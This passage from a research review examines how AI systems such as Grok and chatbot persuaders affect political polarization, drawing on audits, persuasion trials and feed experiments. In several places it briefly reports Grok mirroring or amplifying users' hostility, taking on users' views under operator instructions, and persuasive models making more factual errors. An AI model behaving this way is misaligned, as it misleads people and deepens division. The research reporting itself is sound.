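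X's instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The third was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions). Including it raised the support bias by 0.20. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. Asking for only context and backstory increased the number of neutral claims, while asking for scientific studies reduced it.

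The result about the guideline is better supported than the estimate of Grok's overall lean. The tests with and without the guideline used the same posts and the same judge, GPT-5.4, so any misjudged claims, or differences in how easily supporting material could be found for each post, should largely cancel out in the comparison. The estimate of overall lean is based on one topic and on posts that are about ten years old. It also comes from a reconstruction of the button through the API, not from the live button, and from a model older than Grok 4.5.

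The percentages give a rough measure of how much of a post's stance the explanation keeps if a pro-choice claim counts as 1, a neutral one as 0.5 and a pro-life one as 0. The average claim is 0.63 for pro-choice posts and about 0.23 for pro-life posts. The second figure assumes that 59 percent of the claims about pro-life posts were supportive, as the estimated bias implies. The posts are at 1 and 0, so the explanations reduce the distance between the two sides from 1 to about 0.40. The explanations' midpoint is 0.43 instead of 0.50, a slant of 0.07 toward the pro-life side.

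If people accepted the explanations in place of the posts, this feature would therefore narrow the gap between the two camps while shifting both slightly in the same direction. But people read the explanation alongside the post. Someone who sees a pro-life post followed by several supporting facts may be more convinced than if they had seen the post alone, and the same could happen with a pro-choice post. Whether the feature narrows or widens the gap depends on how readers combine the two texts, which the audit did not test.

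### Whom Grok mirrors

Grok's answers could reflect its operator, the platform as a whole, or the person who calls it. Each would affect the exaggeration factor, *k*, differently.

The evidence is strongest for the operator's influence, because the slant shrank when Tsirtsis and colleagues removed an instruction. The May incident is further evidence of this influence. An instruction to take a particular position gives everyone the same message, so it adds a slant without raising *k*. As in the earlier calculation, its effect on the gap then depends on whether both camps respond to it alike. Instructions can also change *k*. The July instruction to reflect the tone of a post raised it by making Grok's answers depend more on the user. An instruction to provide only neutral context would lower it by making answers to the two camps more alike.

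How far Grok mirrors the users who call on it is harder to determine. The July replies and the toxic ones show that it can repeat a user's hostility or make it worse, but they are a tiny part of its output. The many requests for support may matter more. If Grok doubled the division between the camps whenever it acted as an advocate, and otherwise passed it on unchanged, the average *k* would be 1.19, just below the threshold, because Grok acts as an advocate in 19.4 percent of exchanges. Among users concerned with political identity, where the share is 31.4 percent, *k* would be 1.31. But the doubling is an assumption, and the observation that Grok rarely flatters people suggests a lower figure. Researchers could measure *k* directly by asking Grok the same political questions from accounts in both camps and comparing the answers.

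There is less evidence that Grok mirrors the platform as a whole. Its search does bring in users' posts. In one exchange collected by Migliarini and colleagues, Grok described the illegal gun trade in Ontario partly from what people on X were saying about it. Such cases show that Grok uses posts in its answers, but not that its answers reproduce the posts' political balance. The fact-checks and the audit don't separate the effect of training on X from the effect of Grok's other training text. If Grok did convey the platform's division accurately, *k* would be 1, although the imbalance in who posts could still make the camps look further apart than they are.

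## Experiments on people exposed to AI-written political text

View counts show how many people could have read Grok's answers, but not whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Testing that requires measuring people's opinions before and after they encounter AI-written text. Most of these experiments use private conversations with a chatbot. A few examine what people write with an AI's help, which is relevant to how AI-written text affects what its readers post next.

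### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group.

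Facts seem to account for most of the persuasion. Models told to use evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Adapting the arguments to the person added less than half a point. A personalized assistant is therefore more likely to affect polarization through the side it takes with each person than through tailoring its arguments. Models that used more facts also made more errors. One version of GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right when told to use evidence, and 78 percent when it wasn't.

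*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Grok 4.20, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first two of its four studies, the models moved people by 13.9 points, while elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3.

Much of this effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If someone starts at 50 and the model argues for 100, these shifts correspond to a platform influence, *β*, of 0.26 right after the conversation and 0.04 months later. The earlier calculation mostly used 0.3, so it fits people who have such conversations often. But if someone posts the same evening as the conversation, the post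 may express the full shift, and it remains available as training data after the writer's opinion has drifted back.

An average shift is a poor measure of the gap between two camps, because people who disagree with a model move further than others. In the 2025 experiments, they moved by 15.2 points. If they made up half the participants, as assumed here, the rest moved by only 3.6 points, partly because they had less room to move. The table applies these two numbers to two equal camps and assumes that arguments for either side work equally well.

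| What the assistant argues for | Immediate effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| The same side with everyone | Narrows by about 12 points |
| The side each person opposes | Narrows by about 30 points |
| The side each person already supports | Widens by about 7 points |

An assistant with a strong slant could bring the camps closer together, as long as its opponents are willing to listen to it. Averaging models predict this because people's views in those models shift toward what they hear, in proportion to how far away they started. In a backlash, opponents' views would shift away from the assistant's.

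People with more extreme views may sometimes become entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests this, based on the researchers' reading of conversations between 336 people and chatbots that framed their arguments in terms of political values. Entrenchment can't be the usual reaction, because in the 2026 experiments 48 percent of those who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI. But if the exceptions are mostly people with extreme views, they matter more for the loop than their number suggests, since such people write a large share of political posts.

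### From a private conversation to a public reply

A person in a private chat has agreed to take part, and the model can answer each of their objections, whereas a bystander on X sees one short answer to someone else's question, probably while scrolling.

The 2025 experiments measured part of this difference by having some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of conversing with the AI. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. Length also matters. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made their AI write at human speed and cut its messages from 294 words to 55, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

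Even the shortened version had about six exchanges with each person, and the people who read the 200-word messages were paid study participants. A single Grok reply probably moves a bystander by much less than 7 points, though these experiments can't show how much less. Experiments that alter people's feeds are closer to casual reading, but they change which posts people see, not what an assistant tells them. Seeing Grok's name on a reply may not make readers more skeptical of it. Research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not find that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive.

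Private chat persuades more, and it also lets an assistant take a different side with each person, so it could more easily widen the gap.

### Chatbots that reduce polarization

Several experiments have measured polarization as an outcome, and most published results show a reduction. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials with representative American samples on the war in Ukraine and on immigration. Chatbots reduced polarization on both issues. In the first trial, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted at least a month.

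An AI may be able to shift political views without arguing. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants, tested a chatbot that asked people to spell out the arguments for their position. Compared with reflective writing and two other AI tasks, the chatbot moderated extreme positions on one policy, gun restrictions based on mental health.

Dislike of the other party, or affective polarization, may respond to different things than opinions on issues do. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the researchers measured both. They gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a party and a position on an issue, each chosen in relation to the participant's own. As the title indicates, they conclude that a chatbot can reduce polarization by defying what people expect of a party's supporters. Grok has no declared party, so it can't defy those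 expectations in quite the same way.

In all of these studies, researchers chose the AI's role, usually one that might reduce polarization. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots oppose people's most polarized positions. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared an AI that tried to win a debate with one that looked for common ground. People on X choose the role themselves, and in about a fifth of exchanges they want Grok to back them up. The results show that a chatbot can reduce polarization when someone designs it to, but not that a general-purpose assistant does.

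### Writing with an assistant

People also use AI to write their own posts, and these go into the next training set under a human name. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed that writing with AI can also change the writer's views. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from an assistant that favored one answer. They leaned toward that answer both in their texts and in a survey afterward.

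*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines how readers perceive AI-written political text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT also wrote a version of each paragraph, based on the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it expressed their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of these versions and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 percent of cases.

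About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry, when AI had written the paragraph. All three models distorted raters' impressions of the writers in broadly the same way. The distortion was about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from a rating or notes.

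This is better evidence of exaggeration than the classifier scores in Tsirtsis and colleagues' editing experiment, because human readers judged the texts. If both camps exaggerate this way, their posts will look further apart than their opinions. An assistant that learned accurately from those posts would then overstate the gap, just as it would if the most extreme users wrote the most.

The writers accepted the text even though they did not want to seem more extreme. Warning them about the distortion changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Generating several drafts and using a trained model to select the one closest to the writer's own stance cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent.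 In terms of the self-training models, users' choices can favor exaggerated text even when the users object to exaggeration.

In a separate study with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer's image most, and was not significant where the distortion was small.

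### Reddit after the release of ChatGPT

If writing assistants make people sound more extreme but less angry, the same pattern might appear on a whole platform. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for it in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people, comparing the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with the three months after. To remove seasonal patterns, they subtracted the change across the same date a year earlier.

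The study measured political slant by the phrases people used. Phrases that Democrats favored in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence", count toward −1, and those that Republicans favored, such as "gas prices", count toward 1. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning users moved 0.003 to the left and comments by conservative-leaning users moved about 0.003 to the right. Average toxicity also fell by about 0.002 and average hostility by about 0.004, both on scales with a maximum of 1.

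The gap in the posts grew by 0.006 on a scale 2 units long. The researchers consider this substantial because most comments are so close to zero that a shift of 0.003 moves a typical comment on either side into the most extreme 30 percent. The drop in toxicity also looks large by this kind of comparison, but it is only about 1 percent of the average score of 0.173.

#### Who changed

The growth in slant came mainly from the less active 90 percent of users, whose comments also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Their slant grew about four times as much as that of the most active users. Civility improved more among the most active users, who showed little sign of using AI. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum and that other people adapted to it.

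The researchers also found that comments they classified as AI-assisted moved toward the position of the comment being answered. This softened disagreement in replies to opponents and strengthened the shared view in replies to allies, and the effect was larger for allies. A chatbot that shifts toward the views in the text it is given could therefore widen the gap between opposing sides on a platform where people mostly reply to their own side. Grok similarly adopted users' views under its July 2025 instructions.

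#### What the Reddit data can support

The study measures what people posted, some of it probably with ChatGPT's help. The researchers emphasize that it does not measure anyone's beliefs. It also does not measure the output of a model trained on the forum. It is still useful for understanding the feedback loop, because the next model learns from posts.

The evidence linking the change to AI is weaker than the evidence for the change itself. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they relied partly on a detector from 2019. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being written by a human, even though nine of the twelve months of data came before ChatGPT existed. They labeled the 30 percent of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, a group that must include many long, conventional comments that people wrote alone.

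Politics could also explain part of the result. The United States held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT's release, but not the year before. The researchers repeated the analysis with the election and other earlier dates as the starting point and found no similar rise in polarization. These checks make the election a less likely cause, but they can't rule out later events, such as the fight over the next Speaker of the House. A measure based on phrases can also change when people switch topics, even if their positions stay the same.

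The claim about affective polarization, or dislike of the other side specifically, needs the most caution. Among conservative-leaning users, hostility fell by 0.0055 in replies to liberals and by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives. People on the forum became slightly more polite to everyone, so the difference in how they treated allies and opponents hardly changed.

Still, Röttger and colleagues found the same pattern of stronger opinions in a calmer tone when they compared texts by the same writers. Their experiment makes it more plausible that AI contributed to the change on Reddit.

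### A feedback loop in the laboratory

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a simple visual task to follow a bias from people into a model and back to other people, which none of the experiments so far did. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

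The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. Fifty new people then did the task, each time giving their own answer about the faces before seeing the model's, so they could not simply copy its answer. They had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time without the model, and did so 61.4 percent of the time in the last of six blocks with it.

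For comparison, other participants took the model's place. They studied the first group's answers and then answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. When another 50 people saw these participants' answers, their own answers did not become detectably more biased. People changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI and 11 percent of disagreements with another person.

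| "More sad" answers | Through an AI | Through people |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, before the interaction | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, average during the interaction | 56.3% | 51.5% |

Both the AI's answers and its reputation mattered. New participants reached 55.3 percent in the last block when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, and 54.6 percent when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

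In this experiment, the model multiplied a 3-point bias by five, and people eventually adopted about three quarters of the result, which left them with a bias of 11 points. By contrast, in the invented example at the start of this report, a 10-point shift came back as 0.4 points.

How much the model exaggerated the bias depended on how noisy its training data were. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3 percent bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Taori and Hashimoto give a similar example of a classifier that labels every photograph "nurse". Language models that choose their words with some randomness should exaggerate less.

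People may also defer to a computer more easily about faces than about abortion or immigration, because they have no stake in the answer about a face and may reasonably think that a computer sees better in half a second. In another of the experiments, participants who used an accurate algorithm became more accurate, so the mechanism spreads good judgments as well as bad ones.

Another experiment resembles scrolling through a feed. Participants saw a series of AI-generated pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and 85 percent of the pictures showed white men. Afterward, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. Brief, passive exposure can therefore shift judgments, at least for a short while.

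Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the new participants' answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing. They also studied a bias that everyone shared, which in politics would be a slant. The experiment had no opposing groups that could move apart, so it did not test polarization.

### AI text that a group can agree on

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied an AI system that looks for what people have in common, using 5,734 participants. The system, called the Habermas Machine, combines two language models. One drafts statements for a whole group based on its members' opinions, and the other predicts which draft the members will endorse. The members then criticize the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

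*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 percent of cases. Tessler and colleagues found that groups were less divided after the AI mediation, while groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. This suggests that the AI's text had an effect beyond that of contact with other views.

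*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share, so the agreement did not come from ignoring the minority. Critics worry that an AI built to produce consensus may cut short the argument that deliberation is meant to encourage. No independent replication appears to have been published, so the estimated size of the effect rests on the original team's work.

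The system gives everyone in a group the same statement, which it chooses because the members are likely to accept it. Community Notes on X works on a similar principle. Everyone who reads one of Grok's ordinary replies also sees the same text, but Grok doesn't choose that text for how likely readers are to accept it.

#### A pilot with people and Grok in one network

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, put people and Grok 4 Fast together in a network of 25 positions arranged in a grid. Each position started with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, the participant at a position read the neighboring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. A new person took over each human position every round.

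The researchers scored every statement as 1, 0 or −1 and measured polarization as the variance of these scores. The variance started at about 0.99. After eight rounds it was 0.45 with people only, 0.36 on average with Grok only, and 0.20 with half people and half Grok.

The mixed network ended up the least polarized, but the researchers ran it and the human network only once each. They ran the Grok-only network 21 times, and judging from the published interval around its average, single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. If human and mixed networks vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary.

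The task also encouraged agreement because it asked participants for the group's view instead of their own. When the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion, the final variance in Grok-only networks rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The mixed network's variance was low, but this figure doesn't capture the complete disappearance of statements against the claim. A minority view can vanish in much the same way when a model trains on its own output. Each person took part only once and wrote on behalf of the group, so the pilot tracked changes in the statements, not in anyone's beliefs.

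More simulations with AI alone would not settle the question. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of AI agents started with the beliefs that real participants had brought to a discussion of a puzzle. The AI groups reached full agreement far more often than the human groups had.

### Which designs can detect a change in the gap

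In a typical persuasion trial, an AI argues for one position and researchers report the average shift in opinion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which included Grok 4, used chatbots that argued for immigration or against a higher minimum wage. If researchers reported the shift separately for each political camp, the same data could often show how the gap between the camps changed.

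| Study | What the researchers followed | Does it track a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinions after a private chat | Mainly the average shift, with a separate figure for people who disagreed |
| Walter | Polarization on two issues | Yes, after chats designed to reduce it |
| Röttger and colleagues | How writers come across, and readers' opinions | No, but it tracks how extreme each writer seems |
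| Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues | Slant and tone of posts | Yes, in posts but not in beliefs |
| Glickman and Sharot | Judgments of faces and other images | No, only a bias that everyone shares |
| Tessler and colleagues | Opinions in discussion groups | Division within each group, not between parties |
| Gaubert and colleagues | Statements in a network | Variance of the statements, not of beliefs |

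To measure Grok's effect on the gap, researchers could show its public replies to randomly chosen members of both camps, hide them from others, and track everyone's opinions and posts for several months. To capture indirect effects like Ana's on Ben in the earlier example, they would have to randomize whole communities instead of individuals.

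## Field experiments on social media feeds

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on Grok, but researchers have run similar ones on the algorithms that decide which posts people see. Feed ranking is the best available comparison for two reasons. Like an assistant, a ranking algorithm learns from what people do on a platform and changes what they read there. Researchers have also randomly assigned real users to different feeds for weeks or months and then asked about their political views. Most of this evidence concerns the third link of the loop, how readers' opinions respond.

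The comparison is imperfect because a ranking algorithm only selects posts, while an assistant writes them. A feed also gets much more of people's attention than Grok's public replies do. In one experiment on X, participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, whereas half of Grok's replies get 20 views or fewer in total. If changing a person's entire feed has a small effect, Grok's public replies probably have a smaller one, unless Grok's answers are much more persuasive than ordinary posts.

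### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let people choose between a "For you" feed, put together by an algorithm, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the "For you" feed and the rest the "Following" feed, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some and off for others.

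The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
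| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A shortage of participants can't explain this difference, because the group that started with the algorithm was three times as large as the group that started without it.

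Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. The opinion gap may still have widened, because the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If Democrats, 46 percent of the sample, did not move at all, everyone else must have moved by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, and the gap between the two groups would have grown by the same amount. This resembles the earlier calculation in which one camp follows a slant and the other ignores it. However, the sample was too small to test party differences reliably, so the wider gap is only a plausible reading of the data.

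#### How the effect could last

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained for several hundred participants. News organizations wrote 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27 percent compared with 22 percent. Conservative posts increased from 14.6 percent of the chronological feed to 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts increased less, from 32.0 to 33.0 percent.

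People who had the algorithm switched on began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these choices would affect what people saw even if they later turned the algorithm off. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Gauthier and colleagues argue that turning the algorithm off had so little effect because its long-time users had already followed the accounts it recommended and kept seeing their posts.

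This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant switched the algorithm on and later off. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study began. People who preferred a chronological feed were older and more often had a college degree. The researchers adjusted for such differences but acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in personality.

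### Moving hostile posts up or down

A smaller experiment on X changed how people felt about the other party within days. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans for ten days in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, final version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed as it loaded. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgments of politicized facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing, and they made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

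Participants saw their normal feed for three days. The extension then moved these posts far down the feed for some participants. For others, it added posts of this kind that matched their own politics, about 11 a day on average. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. The day after the experiment, participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to polarizing posts | Warmth toward the other party | 95 percent interval |
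|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizing posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Polarizing posts added | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues find that these effects equal about 3 and 3.6 years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. A two-degree change sounds large in those terms mostly because national averages move slowly. The intervals are also wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimates. The experiment also cannot show how the effect depends on the number of hostile posts, since removing nearly all of them had about as large an effect as adding a few.

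It's unlikely that participants just gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. In surveys in the feed, participants reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer of the posts, and 5 points angrier when they saw more. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. The researchers did not follow participants beyond that survey, so it isn't known whether the change in warmth lasted.

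#### Why dislike changed in one experiment and not the other

The University of St.Gallen's summary of the seven-week experiment, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities. That may be true of party membership, but it can't fully explain why affective polarization stayed the same, since Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party in a week.

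The difference in content is a better explanation. Piccardi and colleagues picked out hostile posts and left the rest of the feed largely unchanged. Switching between X's own feeds changed many things at once. People saw more posts from activists but also more entertainment, which rose from 42 to 52 percent of posts. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts as liberal or conservative rather than friendly or hostile, so hostility may have differed little between the two feeds.

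Other differences could have contributed. The ten-day experiment took place during a presidential campaign and included only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. It also measured warmth toward the other party on its own, while the seven-week experiment's main analysis combined feelings about the parties with party identification.

#### A six-month test on three platforms

A larger experiment suggests that changing what people see can have a small effect over a longer period. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives designed to show more constructive or informative content.

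Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers equate this with about two and a half years of its historical increase. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. On a broader index that also covered friendships across party lines, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations.

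| Change to the ranking | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|
| Moves constructive posts up | Not significant |
| Moves constructive posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Adds political posts that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replaces political posts with ones both parties should value | Not significant |
| Adds news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

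The news result is relevant to X because X's algorithm did the reverse in 2023, cutting the share of posts from news organizations by more than half. The ranking that favored posts both parties would value is the closest to how Community Notes selects notes, and it had no detectable effect by itself. But all five estimates pointed toward less polarization, and with 1,300 to 1,450 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences between groups.

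Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three, so an effect this close to zero could be due to chance. They found no change in empathy for the other side or in support for political violence. Their estimate is more believable because it is close to the results of Piccardi and colleagues and of an earlier experiment by Ro'ee Levy. Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they disagreed with and found a 0.96-degree reduction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same change for everyone might have a larger effect.

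A platform would not necessarily lose users by changing its feed this way. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X. They also reported somewhat worse experiences, mainly when the extension added news or posts that defied stereotypes.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before these studies, the best evidence came from a partnership between academics and Meta during the 2020 presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet neither issue nor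 affective polarization changed significantly.

Two further experiments in the project had similar results. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and stated their finding in the paper's title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, who worked on the project.

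The result about like-minded sources seems to conflict with the averaging models, in which hearing less from one's own camp brings the camps together. One possible reason is that a Facebook feed is only part of what people hear. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers noted that people also get news from television, radio, the internet and conversation. The experiment may have greatly changed the balance of what people heard from each camp on Facebook while hardly changing the balance overall.

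#### The dispute over the null results

Critics have questioned whether the algorithm in the Meta experiments was typical. From early November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to limit false claims about the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that these changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw in the normal feed. A statement from University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, puts the reduction in views of misinformation at 24 percent or more. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

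This criticism is strongest against the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, and weaker against the finding on polarization. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the experiment can't show whether Facebook's algorithm changes people's attitudes in ordinary times, but they did not show that attitudes would have changed if Meta had left the algorithm alone.

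The experiment on X also suggests that a null result from turning an algorithm off is weak evidence that it never had an effect. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, for people who had used it for years. Gauthier and colleagues did the same to more than 1,800 of their participants on X and also found no effect, even though switching the algorithm on did change opinions.

Others object to Meta's role. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the company said it had no authority to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods. The project's independent evaluator called this "independence by permission". A newer Meta-backed study has drawn the same complaint. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026)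 notes that 12 of the study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees and that all the measurements came from the company's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

Meta's involvement is a reason to want independent tests, but it probably didn't cause the null result for the chronological feed, because researchers with no ties to X got the same result when they switched off X's algorithm. The two sides largely agree about the limits of a short study. Fortune reported that the researchers in the Meta study said from the start that a study of a few months can't measure the long-term impact of algorithms people had already used for years.

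### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Experiments on video recommendations avoid some of these problems because the researchers control the algorithm. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments included 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. Some participants saw two recommendations for each side, while others saw three that supported the side of the video they had just watched and one that opposed it.

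The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on what they thought. They raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Most of the estimated effects on opinion were statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment, conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. The other two experiments did not replicate these results.

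The first video influenced opinions more than the slant of the recommendations did. Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a conservative one. The estimated differences were two to three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the experiments could detect. So participants were open to persuasion, at least by a video they had not chosen. Slanted recommendations changed the mix of videos only moderately, and participants still chose among those videos.

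The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that an algorithm leads people to ever more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and again this did not change their opinions substantially. Liu and colleagues found no such escalation in YouTube's actual recommendations, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

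The average session lasted only 23 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people. Even so, in the experiments described earlier, nine minutes of conversation with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's views by 9.4 points out of 100. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that an assistant arguing for a position can change views far more in one sitting than an algorithm that slightly changes the choice of videos.

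### What carries over to an assistant

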